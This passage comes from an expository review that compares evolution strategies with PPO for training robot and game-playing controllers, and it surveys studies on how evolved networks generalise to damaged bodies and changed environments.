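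PPO does better with random launches because it learns from the advantage over its critic's prediction, not from the reward alone. Suppose a skilful attempt starts from a hard launch and scores −4, while a clumsy one starts from an easy launch and scores 1. An ES moves towards the weights that produced the clumsy attempt. If PPO's critic predicts −5 for the hard launch and 2 for the easy one, the advantages are 1 and −1, so PPO reinforces the skilful play.

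This works only if the critic can predict the effect of the conditions. Milano and Nolfi suggest that the ES might do better where that effect is hard to predict. Engineers can help the critic predict it by providing information that is available in the simulator but not on the real robot, since only the policy has to run on the robot.

An ES can reduce the effect of luck by averaging more episodes, but halving the noise takes four times as many. Milano and Nolfi found a cheaper way. The OpenAI ES already tests each noise vector ε together with its negative, and uses the difference between the two scores. They gave both copies in a pair the same conditions c, so the difference becomes

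R(θ + σε; c) − R(θ − σε; c)

An easy launch cancels out if it adds the same number of points to both scores. In practice it may help one copy more than the other, so some luck remains. GRPO gets a similar benefit by comparing answers to the same prompt.

The change significantly improved the ES's performance, but Milano and Nolfi report this result only for the version with balanced launches, so it is unclear whether shared conditions would be enough for the ES to succeed in the original game. The experiment also measures learning in varied conditions and does not test the trained players in new ones.

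### New bodies and surroundings

In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Pinville, Koos and colleagues (2011) distinguish robustness, or working in conditions close to those in training, from broader generalisation to different ones. They note that evolution usually tests controllers in one or a few environments, so success elsewhere is not guaranteed. Even a longer test can cause failure. Song and colleagues trained simulated robots in episodes of 500 steps. When they extended the episodes to 1,000 steps, robots that had not yet adapted could fall soon after step 500.

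Training under varied conditions can help evolved networks as well as gradient-trained ones. In *Robust optimization through neuroevolution* (2019), Pagliuca and Nolfi evolved networks under changing conditions so that they would work immediately in new conditions. Their networks beat the best available hand-designed controllers in a car-racing simulation. CMA-ES and a related method were the most effective of the evolutionary algorithms they tested, but they did not compare these with gradient-based reinforcement learning.

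A store of evolved behaviours can also help. Cully and colleagues tested their simulated six-legged robot on slopes with a store of gaits that had all evolved on flat ground. On slopes of up to ten degrees in either direction, the robot found a gait faster than 0.2 metres per second in fewer than 15 trials, even with a leg missing. In experiments by Chalumeau and colleagues, evolved collections performed best under most of the extreme changes to gravity or leg strength, though the best method for building them also used policy gradients.

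In *Decentralized Evolution of Hexapod Gaits with Independent Leg Controllers*, Parker and colleagues (2026) tracked fitness during evolution with one leg disabled, using ten runs for each of the six legs. This tests whether evolution can find a gait for a damaged body, not whether a gait that evolved on an intact robot would survive the damage.

Two 2020 studies are often the best examples of evolved networks that generalise well. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha used CMA-ES to train agents for a car-racing game and a Doom level. Each agent divides the screen into small patches, scores them and passes only the positions of the highest-scoring ones to its controller. The car-racing agent could still drive when the researchers changed the colours or added irrelevant objects, while agents that used the whole image did much worse. It failed when the background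 changed drastically.

The design explains most of this result. The controller never receives the colours directly, so it cannot come to depend on them. Evolution helped by making the design easy to train, because an ES can handle the non-differentiable step of picking the top few patches and ordinary backpropagation cannot.

Najarro and Risi, in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, used an ES to evolve learning rules instead of weights. Each connection has its own rule, which keeps changing the connection's weight according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. The weights start at random in every episode, so the network has to organise itself while the robot moves. They evolved the rules on a simulated four-legged robot, both intact and with one front leg damaged, then tested them with the other front leg damaged.

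The network with learning rules still walked on the new body. Najarro and Risi also used the same kind of ES to evolve an ordinary network with fixed weights. This network walked further than the first on the two bodies it had trained with, but failed on the new one. Since evolution produced both networks, the learning rules must explain the difference.

Such designs do not always need evolution. In 2018, Miconi, Clune and Stanley trained networks with similar learning rules by backpropagation, although on different tasks. An ES is more clearly useful when a design includes abrupt choices, such as the selection of patches in Tang and colleagues' work or the hill-climbing step on the Minitaur. Even then, a gradient method can sometimes train a smoother version of the design, but none of these studies tested whether that version would generalise as well.
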